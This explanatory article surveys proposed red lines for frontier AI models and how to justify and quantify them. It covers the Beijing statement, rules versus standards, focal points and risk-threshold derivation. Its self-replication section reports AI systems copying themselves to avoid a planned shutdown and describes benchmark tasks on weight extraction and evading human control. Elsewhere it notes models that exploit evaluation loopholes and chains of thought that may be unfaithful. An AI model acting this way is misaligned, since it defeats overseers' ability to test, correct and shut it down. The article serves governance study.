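# Red Lines for Frontier AI Models and Their Justification

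## What is a red line for an AI model?

A red line for an AI model is a limit, stated in advance, that the people who build or use the model must not cross, either at all or until a stated condition holds. For example, a government might forbid training a model with more than a given amount of computation, or a company might promise to halt work on any model that could copy itself onto other machines. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to arms control, humanitarian law and the ethics of absolute constraints. The treaties that ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines all rest on the claim that some risks call for prohibition, however carefully they are managed.

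Most of the proposals concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and gives no fixed figure for model size or computation. Unlike a fixed numerical threshold, this boundary moves as the technology improves, so a rule for "frontier models" will cover different models each year.

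### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict a huge body of text and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, often by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, whether the answer is correct. According to the report, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra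 computation at the time of use. A red line that applies only to pretraining would not restrict those sources of progress.

Much of that extra computation goes into a chain of thought (CoT), the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers or acts. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer. A reasoning model first wrote out what each line suggested, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. But just before choosing it, the model wrote that the pencil and the candle seemed to fit well, so the answer did not follow cleanly from the text.

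An overseer would want a model's chain of thought to be legible and faithful. It is legible if a person or another model can understand it, and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) states that chains of thought are often meaningfully correlated with a model's high-level reasoning but need not match its internal computation, so faithfulness is not guaranteed.

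### The Beijing statement

The second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced an early list of red lines. IDAIS brings together senior scientists from China and the West. *AI Safety in China #13* reports that 24 experts signed the resulting statement, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying.

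IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance. None should take actions that unduly increase its own power, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. None should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious losses, or to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines. The signatories wanted developers to carry the burden of proof, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. They also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

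Participants at a dialogue in Venice that September discussed how to keep anyone from breaching the lines. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the fifth dialogue, held in London in 2026, dealt with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, has taken the idea to governments.

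### The parts of a red line

Each of the Beijing lines is a sentence or two long, and nobody could enforce one as written. An inspector would need to know which property to measure, what value a model must not exceed, which test to use, what happens if the model exceeds that value, and under what condition the limit can be lifted. Drink-driving law specifies all five: blood alcohol, a maximum concentration, a breath or blood test, the loss of a licence, and the terms for getting it back.

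Two research groups have tested models against the red line "no autonomous self-replication" and reached different verdicts, largely because each had to fill in the line's missing details itself. This should be one of the easier red lines to specify fully, since copying involves identifiable actions and outcomes. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, contrasts it with a line against "power-seeking", which might cover even a persuasive answer or a request for more computing power.

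*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University, 2025) defines self-replication as a system creating "a running, separated copy of itself" with the same functions, on a device it can access. The study gave each of 32 systems ten tries. To succeed, a system had to get into the target device, transfer its own code and weights, install the model, and start a copy that responded to messages. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, and the success rate rose from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. An earlier paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), had declared the red line crossed when OpenAI and Google still rated their own flagship models at the lowest risk level for self-replication.

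*RepliBench*, a benchmark from the UK government's AI Security Institute, splits self-replication "in the wild" into four abilities: extracting the model's own weights from a controlled environment, deploying them on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and holding on to those machines while evading human control. Given ten tries, the best of seven frontier models was more likely than not to succeed at least once on 15 of the 20 families of tasks, and on the hardest versions of 9. No model got past an identity check that required a forged document and a matching photograph. The Institute concluded that the models could not yet perform every component of self-replication, and that a model which passed every task might still fail to combine the abilities.

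The Beijing signatories wrote that no system should be *able* to copy itself, while other versions of the red line forbid only the act. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that success rates on the Institute's self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, but the Institute had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Pan and colleagues report cases in which a system working on an unrelated task learned of a planned shutdown and copied itself unprompted. In their main experiment, however, the researchers told the systems to replicate. The systems had no human help, but they arguably had the "explicit human approval" that the Beijing wording allows. All these results concern models from 2025 or earlier, and today's models may do better.

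The table shows the Beijing wording beside one possible way to complete it. The entries in the last column are illustrations, and each would need its own justification.

| Part | Beijing wording | A possible completion |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Ability to copy itself without human approval and assistance | Ability to set up a working copy on an outside machine, starting inside the developer's secured network |
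| Value | No number | One success in 100 tries |
| Test | None specified | Independent evaluators instruct the model to try, with the best tools available |
| Consequence | None specified for the model | The developer stops training and using the model |
| Condition for lifting | None | New security measures defeat every try in a repeat of the test |

Even this version would not fit every model. If a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, no secured network contains the model, and the developer cannot add one later. The other half of the Beijing clause, on systems that "improve" themselves, is even harder to define. Participants in an expert session summarised in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) pointed out that developers already use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems. This process is continuous, so any cut-off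 will look arbitrary to some people.

### Five kinds of line

Red lines also differ in what they restrict. Some forbid a use, as most existing prohibitions do. A model may be capable of public social scoring, for instance, but the EU's AI Act bans people from deploying it for that purpose. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that national law concentrates on uses, while the international debate on red lines is largely about capabilities.

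A red line can instead forbid a behaviour, meaning something the system must not do no matter who asks. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* gives the example of an AI agent that must not spy on people through webcams, even when spying would help it with a legitimate request. Regulators usually punish a forbidden use after it happens, but for a forbidden behaviour they can also impose design requirements beforehand, as they do for aircraft.

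Capability limits go further, since they apply to what a model could do, even if it never does it. A limit may cover one dangerous skill, such as self-replication, or general ability. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on general ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He suggested using perplexity, which measures how badly a pretrained model predicts unseen text. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a capability limit would set a minimum perplexity.

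Some red lines limit the resources used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a third of the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. Since many existing models are already in public hands, the draft would also ban post-training them with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Computation is easier to measure than capability, but it is only a proxy for it. Participants in The Future Society's session warned that better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computation, so a fixed limit permits more capable models every year.

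The last kind of red line requires a model to keep some property, such as legible reasoning. It can restrict the model's design or require a particular result. In an online discussion, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, one side favours banning the training of models that reason in internal numbers instead of words ("neuralese"). The other favours requiring that monitors can still catch a model attempting sabotage, whatever its design.

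### Red lines and triggers

Many published thresholds resemble red lines, but a developer may cross them if it meets the requirements they trigger. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, which brings further duties. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) groups both figures with the capability thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which require stronger security and controls on release. The draft treaty's threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> training operations, a tenth of the EU's figure, is a red line because a developer who crosses it has broken the rule.

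*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, distinguishes red lines from yellow lines. Red lines are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines are early warnings that call for stronger measures. A single company document can contain both. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one in which a "critical" rating means that the company will stop development if it cannot reduce the risk, while "high" and "moderate" ratings lead only to extra precautions.

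The best-known corporate promise is a borderline case. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, naming the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. Governments made a looser pledge at the same summit. Twenty-seven nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

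The promise to stop in the Seoul text is a red line, though a conditional and voluntary one. It is nearly the opposite of the Beijing statement, in which scientists named the properties that worried them but attached no consequence to a particular model that crossed a line. The companies in Seoul accepted a consequence, which is lifted if mitigations bring the risk back under the threshold, but each company chooses the property, the value and the test. The text does state that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", and that companies should take advice from trusted actors, including their home governments, when setting them.

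### What a good line looks like

In 2025, members of a World Economic Forum council, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, proposed that a red line should ideally have three properties. The first is clarity, meaning that the prohibited behaviour is well defined and measurable. The second is obvious unacceptability, meaning that crossing the line does severe harm and clearly violates social norms. The third is universality, meaning that the line applies in the same way across contexts, countries and times. The council members added that compliance should be demanding enough to push developers to improve their safety engineering well beyond simply filtering a model's outputs.

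Russell and the other council members then checked their nine sample red lines against these criteria, and several did not meet them. Whether an answer counts as advice on weapons of mass destruction depends on the asker's intent and background knowledge. Defamation has grey areas, and its definition varies between legal systems, as do the groups that discrimination law protects.

The council had behaviours in mind, and its criteria conflict when applied to the other kinds of line. A cap on training computation does well on clarity, because an inspector can count operations. It does badly on obvious unacceptability, because a training run hurts nobody at the moment it passes 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the case against it rests on what the finished model might later do. A ban on helping with biological weapons has nearly universal support, but its boundary is very hard to measure. One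 researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described the same trade-off for lines on self-improving AI, saying that the more concrete the line, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that prompted it.

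## Why commit to a bright line instead of judging each case?

The alternative to a red line is to let experts judge each model. They can weigh evidence that nobody foresaw when drafting a rule, and they need not stop a harmless model because it exceeds a numerical threshold. Anyone who prefers a fixed line has to explain why it is worth giving up this flexibility. Several of the usual explanations support only caution in general, which a strict panel of experts could also provide.

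### Cost and predictability

Lawyers know this as the choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards. A rule usually takes more work to create, because lawmakers must decide in advance what it covers. A standard usually takes more work to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later.

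It follows that the number of cases matters. Suppose a rule costs R to write and r each time someone applies it, and a standard costs S to write and s each time. Over n cases the rule is cheaper if

n × (s − r) > R − S.

In a hypothetical example, the rule takes 60 weeks of expert work to write and 2 weeks to apply to each model, while the standard takes 10 weeks to write and 7 to apply. The rule takes 50 more weeks to write but saves 5 weeks per model, so the total work is equal at ten models and the rule takes less work beyond that.

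This supports red lines less than it seems to, because few companies build frontier models and the technology changes so fast that a rule may need rewriting before it has applied to many models. If the experts in the example had to start again every year and saw only six models a year, the standard would be cheaper. The case for a rule is stronger if it also covers decisions inside a company, such as whether to continue a training run or let staff use a new model, because companies make those decisions far more often than they release models.

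Kaplow's stronger argument for rules is that they are predictable. People are more likely to obey the law if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. A developer who knows the limit before pretraining starts can plan the model to stay within it. Under a standard, the developer learns whether the model is allowed only after paying to train it, and by then has a strong reason to dispute an unfavorable ruling.

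Kaplow also separated the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be. A rule can contain many conditions and exceptions, so a red line need not be crude. But each exception takes work to draft and gives people one more thing to argue about.

### Agreeing with a rival

A developer and its rivals may each be willing to stop at some point if the others do too, but they have to settle on the same point. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), argued that people in this position look for a conspicuous option that each expects the others to expect, now called a focal point. A negotiator who retreats from demanding 60 per cent to demanding 50 can often hold there, even if their only argument is "If not here, where?" If they retreat to 49, the other side will expect them to keep retreating.

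Schelling applied the idea to limits in war. The restraint over poison gas in the Second World War rested largely on a tacit understanding. The two sides could have imagined many partial limits, such as using gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning. Any of these would have raised questions about how much gas was allowed, where and in what circumstances, while "no gas" raised none. Both superpowers likewise still recognised a boundary between nuclear weapons and all others in the late 1950s, even though some nuclear weapons were by then small enough to serve as a kind of artillery. No limit on their size would have been as obvious to both sides.

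Schelling proposed a thought experiment to check this. Several people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, and they win a prize if they all write the same one. He predicted that people who chose a simple limit would match others, and that people who chose an elaborate one would match few or none. He had no data for this prediction and did not claim that the experiment proved which limits would hold in a real war.

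Applied to AI, the argument favours lines at zero, such as "no self-replication", over lines at some other number. Other numbers may still work, because people who negotiate openly are drawn to round ones. In Schelling's example, members of the relief agency UNRRA considered many formulas for their contributions and settled on 1 per cent of gross national product. The limits on training computation described earlier are also round numbers, but they are three different powers of ten. Although they serve different purposes, a developer asked to stop at one of them can always propose the next power of ten instead.

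People settle on a focal point because it stands out, so it may be unfair to one side or inconvenient for both. It is also fragile. Schelling warned that the first use of nuclear weapons in a limited war would largely discredit that limit "for all time", since neither side could count on it in the next war. A company that crosses an agreed line may similarly weaken it, even if the model in question is harmless.

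Judging case by case gives rival companies no shared rule to follow, as an argument in August 2026 showed. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and kept its largest planned run on hold. In *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*, a page of notes on the online forum LessWrong, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie urged Anthropic to pause as well, if only for a week. One reply speculated that OpenAI had lost nothing by pausing, because its training was producing models that misbehaved too badly to make good products. Without an industry-wide line, the two sides had to guess at OpenAI's motives. A line that specified what to stop, and for how long, would have given Anthropic something to match.

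### Deciding before the pressure arrives

People sometimes precommit, restricting their own future choices because they expect to choose badly when the time comes. AI developers have an obvious reason to do this. A company with a finished model has already paid to build it, and its competitors may be about to launch theirs. A startup founder quoted in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) said, "Holding a model back is expensive", and added that AI companies have to keep raising billions of dollars from investors, who want to see revenue grow. A limit chosen a year earlier, before anyone knew which model it would stop, is less likely to reflect those pressures.

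The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, examined one form of precommitment, the "if-then commitment", which requires safeguards once a model reaches a specified capability, called a tripwire. It observed that the tripwires at the time came with little explanation of how they were chosen. This weakens a precommitment, because managers who want to release a model and cannot find out why their predecessors chose a limit will easily persuade themselves that the limit was a mistake.

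Writing a promise down does not make it binding, and some companies have moved their own lines. A contributor to the August exchange called a published standard "cheap talk", because a company gives up nothing by publishing one, whereas a pause requires a sacrifice that grows with time. Reporting quoted on Segerie's page gives an example. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. Half a dozen people familiar with the team later said it never received this share, and one of them said there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20 per cent. The promise included no way to check whether it had been kept and no penalty for breaking it. Precommitment is therefore a good argument for a line that somebody outside the company can check and enforce, but a much weaker one for a line that the company can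 reinterpret by itself.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Case-by-case judgement usually improves through mistakes. A court, for example, can see the results of one ruling and decide the next case better. This works badly when the first serious mistake is permanent. Nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them, and a regulator's ruling against a model comes too late if the model has already spread beyond human control. A needless halt is easier to correct because the developer can resume work later.

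Irreversible harm strengthens the case for a fixed line because it takes away the experience from which case-by-case judges would normally learn. Otherwise, irreversibility is only an argument for caution, and a panel of experts could also be cautious by demanding a wide margin of safety. Delay can do permanent harm too. Some patients will die waiting for a medicine that AI could have found sooner, and a rival with weaker safeguards may take the lead during a halt in development.

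### An invented example

Any bright line will stop some safe models, and most will let some dangerous ones through. Whether these errors are acceptable depends on how often judging each case goes wrong. As an invented example, suppose developers build 100 models, 5 of which are dangerous.

| | Fixed line | Case-by-case judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Models halted | 20 | 8 |
| Dangerous models halted | 5 | 4 |
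| Safe models halted | 15 | 4 |
| Dangerous models released | 0 | 1 |

The line causes 11 more needless halts than judging each case, but it prevents one dangerous release. It is therefore better only if D > 11 × H, where D is the harm from a dangerous release and H is the harm from a needless halt. Delaying 11 products may not be justified to stop a model from writing convincing scam emails, but few people would hesitate to do it to prevent an engineered epidemic. Estimating D is a separate problem, which recurs whenever anyone tries to derive a threshold from a level of risk.

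The two methods disagree about 12 models, 11 of them safe and one dangerous. If the evidence on all 12 is inconclusive, the burden of proof decides whether they are released. Developers release all 12 if somebody must show that a model is dangerous before anyone can halt it, but hold back all 12 if they must first show that a model is safe. The Beijing signatories wanted developers to carry the burden.

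Case-by-case review can also put the burden of proof on developers. Medicines regulators judge each drug separately and still require the manufacturer to show that it is safe. But a red line settles in advance when the burden begins, so a developer cannot argue that its model is too ordinary to need proof. If developers can supply that proof, many of the 15 safe models will resume after a short delay and H is small. If nobody knows how to prove a frontier model safe, "halt until shown to be safe" means halt indefinitely, and H is much larger.

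If commercial pressure leads the reviewers to give doubtful models the benefit of the doubt, they might halt only 4 models, 2 of them dangerous. The line still halts 20. Compared with the weakened reviewers, it causes 13 more needless halts and prevents 3 more dangerous releases, so it is better if D is greater than about 4.3 × H. A dangerous release therefore needs to do less than half as much harm to justify the line as it did without the pressure.

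Pressure can weaken a line as well. A developer might train a model to score just below the limit on the official test without making it any less dangerous. If one dangerous model gets through this way, the line halts 4 dangerous models out of 5. That is no more than the original reviewers halted, and the line also causes 11 more needless halts, so it is worse however large D is. Compared with the weakened reviewers, it would still prevent 2 more dangerous releases but cause 13 more needless halts, so it would be better if D exceeded 6.5 × H. The precommitment argument therefore depends on a line resisting pressure better than people do. That is plausible for a count of arithmetic operations, but less so for a capability test that the developer designs and runs itself.

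### What AI researchers think

Field and colleagues asked AI researchers about red lines for AI that automates AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former employees of frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profit organisations. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the interviewees disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems in making them work. Many of the doubts were therefore probably about red lines themselves more than the danger.

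The interviewees named three difficulties. One, mentioned earlier, is that a line drifts away from the risk that prompted it as it becomes more concrete. A benchmark score is easy to check, but a model might reach it without speeding up research. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the worry, but it is unclear how to measure it.

Verification and enforcement were also concerns. A researcher at a frontier company said it would be "a nightmare to get people to verify" that they were following the rules. Some participants thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or an unjustifiable amount of surveillance. The vagueness of "self-improvement" makes both problems harder, since even routine optimisation of the software that runs a model might count under a loose reading.

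They also worried about timing and competition. A former frontier-company researcher pointed out that a line set too early could block beneficial work, while one set too late would be useless when people needed it. A researcher still at such a company expected any fixed threshold to look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might reach it without much happening. Another former employee called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", a fair summary of how a developer that adopts a fixed rule gains trustworthiness but gives up case-by-case judgment.

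Five participants clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, often before the interviewer had raised the subject. They most often suggested mandatory reports on progress in automating AI research and more outside visibility into models that companies use only internally. Regulators could then time their response to what they saw instead of guessing years ahead. But someone would still have to decide whether to act on a report, perhaps just when a company is most eager to proceed. Enforcing a red line would also require such reports, so the two approaches are less opposed than they seem in the interviews.

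The study is more useful for the reasons participants gave than for how many gave them. About one in seven of the people invited took part, the sample was not random, and a single researcher identified the themes in the transcripts. The interviewers also defined a red line broadly, as a limit whose crossing "should trigger a big response" from developers or governments, so some participants may have been thinking of a trigger for stronger safeguards and others of an outright ban.

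### Is there anywhere to draw the line?

One interviewee, a scientist at a frontier company, objected to an "all or nothing view" of self-improving AI and expected the change to be gradual. If that is right, there may never be an obvious moment when a model becomes dangerous. Karl von Wendt raised this problem in 2022 in *Where are the red lines for AI?* GPT-3, an early language model, was harmless, and a system vastly more intelligent than any human might be unstoppable, but it is unclear where the tipping point lies between them or what a global law against "dangerous AI" would prohibit.

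Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, put the objection to Segerie after the launch of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Segerie helped to organise. "None of these lines seem very red to me", Habryka wrote. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had asked governments to ensure that AI never lowers the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons. Habryka thought that current models already gave a small but nonzero amount of help with biological weapons. On a literal reading, developers had therefore crossed that line, and Guterres should have been calling for an immediate ban on all AI development. Habryka saw no natural threshold for self-replication either, because models keep getting better at the tests.

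Segerie replied that the campaign had never proposed Guterres's wording. It had deliberately left specific lines out of its call, because including one would probably have made the project fail and because even the core team was unsure how to word them. Leaving them out may have been necessary to win the support of 11 Nobel laureates and 9 former heads of state and ministers. But Schelling observed that a mediator's proposal often becomes the agreement simply because it is the only specific one available. The campaign gave up that advantage, because a call without specific lines gives governments nothing to converge on.

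David Manheim argued in 2026 that developers had already crossed most of the plausible lines. Early proposals would have kept AI systems from acting independently online, but companies now sell agents that browse, click and run code, and one coding tool lets its users turn off every request for approval. In Manheim's account, the capability arrives first and people then argue about definitions. Manheim supports red lines "if, and only if, they have force behind them", and compares the present practice to an old joke in which the managers of a shrinking reservoir keep moving the "Do Not Drink Below This Line" sign further down. Each line that people draw and then ignore makes the next one less useful, much as Schelling feared for limits in war.

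A line can still work without a natural place to stop. The risk of a fatal crash rises smoothly with speed, but a limit of 50 kilometres an hour works because drivers know it, the police can measure speed, and speeding carries a penalty. Segerie made the same point in reply to Habryka, citing aviation and nuclear power, where regulators work with a maximum probability of catastrophe. Segerie did not care whether that maximum was ten times higher or lower, so long as there was a threshold.

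Numerical red lines can be reconciled with Schelling's claim that limits must differ in kind, not just in degree. He was describing agreements reached tacitly or with patchy communication, whereas governments that negotiate openly can choose an arbitrary number. But nothing about an arbitrary number explains why the limit shouldn't be slightly higher, so it depends on enforcement more than "no gas" did. Speed limits are also easier to set and enforce than limits on AI capability. Police can easily measure speed in an undisputed unit, and authorities can use records of many crashes to set the limit. A test of AI capability can go out of date within months, and trial and error is too dangerous a way to find the right limit for a catastrophic risk.

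A red line is easier to draw if it applies to what developers do, because capability may grow smoothly, but starting a training run and publishing a model's weights are distinct acts. Von Wendt had likewise asked which things "no actor should ever be allowed to do". Where a capability test is unavoidable, Segerie suggested that a treaty could fix the principle and leave the test to a technical body, which would update it as the science improved. Experts would still have to use their judgement, but at a scheduled review instead of just before a launch.

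## How can a level of risk be turned into a threshold?

Aviation and nuclear regulators can work with a maximum probability of catastrophe because engineers can connect that probability to a particular machine's design. The equivalent task for AI is to work out how capable a model can be before it exceeds a tolerable level of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) outlines how to do this by stating the tolerable risk, mapping the paths that lead to harm, and finding the capabilities that would raise the risk above that level. A usable red line also needs a safety margin and a test.

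### The derivation, step by step

A risk tolerance is the likelihood and severity of harm that a decision-maker will accept. It has to specify which harms count, where, and over what period. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 12-month period would suit a company's business cycle but could miss a biological weapon that takes years to develop. The numbers in the following example are all invented. Suppose a government will tolerate 0.02 extra catastrophic attacks a year because of a new model, or one every 50 years on average.

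The next step is to describe the path to harm and estimate each part of it. Suppose ten groups a year attempt such an attack, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of success without the model. The expected number of successes is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year. If n is the number of groups, p₀ their chance of success without the model, p₁ their chance with it, and T the tolerance, the model is acceptable if

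n × (p₁ − p₀) ≤ T, which means p₁ ≤ p₀ + T/n.

With ten groups, the limit is 0.1 per cent + 0.02/10 = 0.3 per cent, so the model can triple each group's chances without exceeding it. If 100 groups make the attempt, the limit for the same model falls to 0.12 per cent, which allows it to raise their chances by only a fifth. AI companies are badly placed to know how many groups will try, since governments hold the intelligence on malicious groups.

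The number of groups may also depend on the model. If the model makes an attack look easier and 20 more groups try, the expected number of successes rises from 0.01 to 0.03 even if no group's chance of success improves, and that rise uses up the whole tolerance.

A developer has to translate 0.3 per cent into something it can measure. Suppose an attack has three steps (obtaining the materials, producing the weapon and releasing it), and a group has a 10 per cent chance of completing each one. A model that helps with only one step could raise the chance of completing it to 30 per cent before reaching the limit. A model that helps equally with all three would reach the limit when each chance rose to 14.4 per cent, because the three improvements multiply. Help with all three steps is more realistic, since a model that is good at one technical task is usually good at related ones.

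The next step is to add a safety margin, which the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says the margin should cover improvements to the model after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that users get around. It also finds that companies often leave the margin out. In the example, the government might lower the limit from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. This would cover only a twofold error in the number of groups, because 0.2 per cent is exactly the right limit for 20 groups.

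Finally, someone has to choose a test. In the most direct one, some volunteers get access to the model, others get only ordinary tools, and researchers compare how many in each group complete a harmless version of a step. By the standard formula, the trial needs more than 800 volunteers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a 14.4 per cent success rate from a 10 per cent one at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If there are 100 groups of attackers, the limit for each step is 10.6 per cent, and the trial would need about 37,000 volunteers in each group.

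Developers therefore rely on cheaper tests and estimate what the scores mean. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) first estimates the risk from several kinds of cyberattack without AI, and then how much AI would add. Jackson and colleagues report that human experts, and language models playing the part of experts, judged what each score on two sets of hacking tasks implied for an attacker's chances. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman and colleagues, 2025) adds the useful requirement that different evaluators with the same access should reach the same verdict on a model.

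The test also has to give a warning before the model reaches the limit, because capability can grow between assessments. A low score is weaker evidence than it used to be because, as Tse and colleagues observe, frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

### Nuclear power and aviation

In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those figures, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, a principle known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The upper figure works as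 a red line, while exceeding the lower one triggers more safety work.

These industries also have established ways to check a design against the number. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of two of them, fault trees and event trees. A fault tree works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it, while an event tree works forwards from a first fault to its possible outcomes. Both methods require engineers to list the ways a system might fail, which nobody can yet do for a general-purpose model that millions of people use for different things.

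The tolerances are less scientific than they look. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators mostly copied them from other industries or countries, though some looked at risks that people already accept, such as driving. Few carried out a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Many regulators limit one person's risk of death to one in a million per year. But for an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

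Even the loosest of those figures would make the limit in the invented example much stricter. If a successful attack killed 1,000 people and the tolerance were one in a million per year, which is 20,000 times stricter than 0.02 attacks a year, the limit on each group's chance of success would be 0.10001 per cent. No trial could detect so small a change. A government that applied ordinary industrial standards to catastrophic misuse would therefore in effect forbid any measurable help to attackers, and a developer could comply only by keeping dangerous models away from them.

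There may be good reasons to accept more risk from AI than from a chemical plant, since regulators usually allow more risk where the benefits are greater. But it is hard to say how much more. To work out how much benefit should offset a death, maritime regulators used airlines' revenue as a measure of what flying is worth to society. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because much of the value of a scientific discovery never appears in a company's revenue.

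A tolerance should also depend on how many hazards it covers. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards during a rocket launch, and later replaced these limits with one of 100 in a million for all three together, which kept the total about the same. Similarly, a tolerance for AI-assisted biological attacks alone should be stricter than a tolerance for all kinds of AI catastrophe combined, or the separate allowances will add up to more than anyone intended.

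### Capability as a stand-in for risk

In practice, companies rarely derive thresholds this way. They pick a worrying capability and promise stronger safeguards once a model has it. Koessler and colleagues think this is reasonable for now, because a company can test what its model does far more reliably than it can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. They recommend using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on those thresholds. They would use training computation, a still cruder proxy, only to pick out models for closer examination.

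Likelihood is the main thing lost when a level of risk is turned into a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one company's framework a score of zero on whether it states its risk tolerance in fully quantitative terms. The company describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability for any specific risk. A reader cannot tell whether the company would accept a 1 per cent chance of such harm or only a one in a million chance.

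Capability also leaves out the conditions outside the model that affect risk. A model that can help design a toxin is less dangerous on a company's secure servers than on a public website, and less dangerous still if suppliers refuse to sell the ingredients. A capability limit may therefore be too strict where attackers cannot reach the model, and it may become too lax if more people attempt attacks or society's defences get worse.

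Different capabilities are also hard to compare. A company could set its limits for hacking and biology at very different levels of risk without realising it. Measuring both risks in expected deaths or financial losses would give it a common unit. The EU's Code does not settle this. It makes companies define measurable tiers based on capability before they assess a model, but each company chooses how much risk to accept, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

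### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

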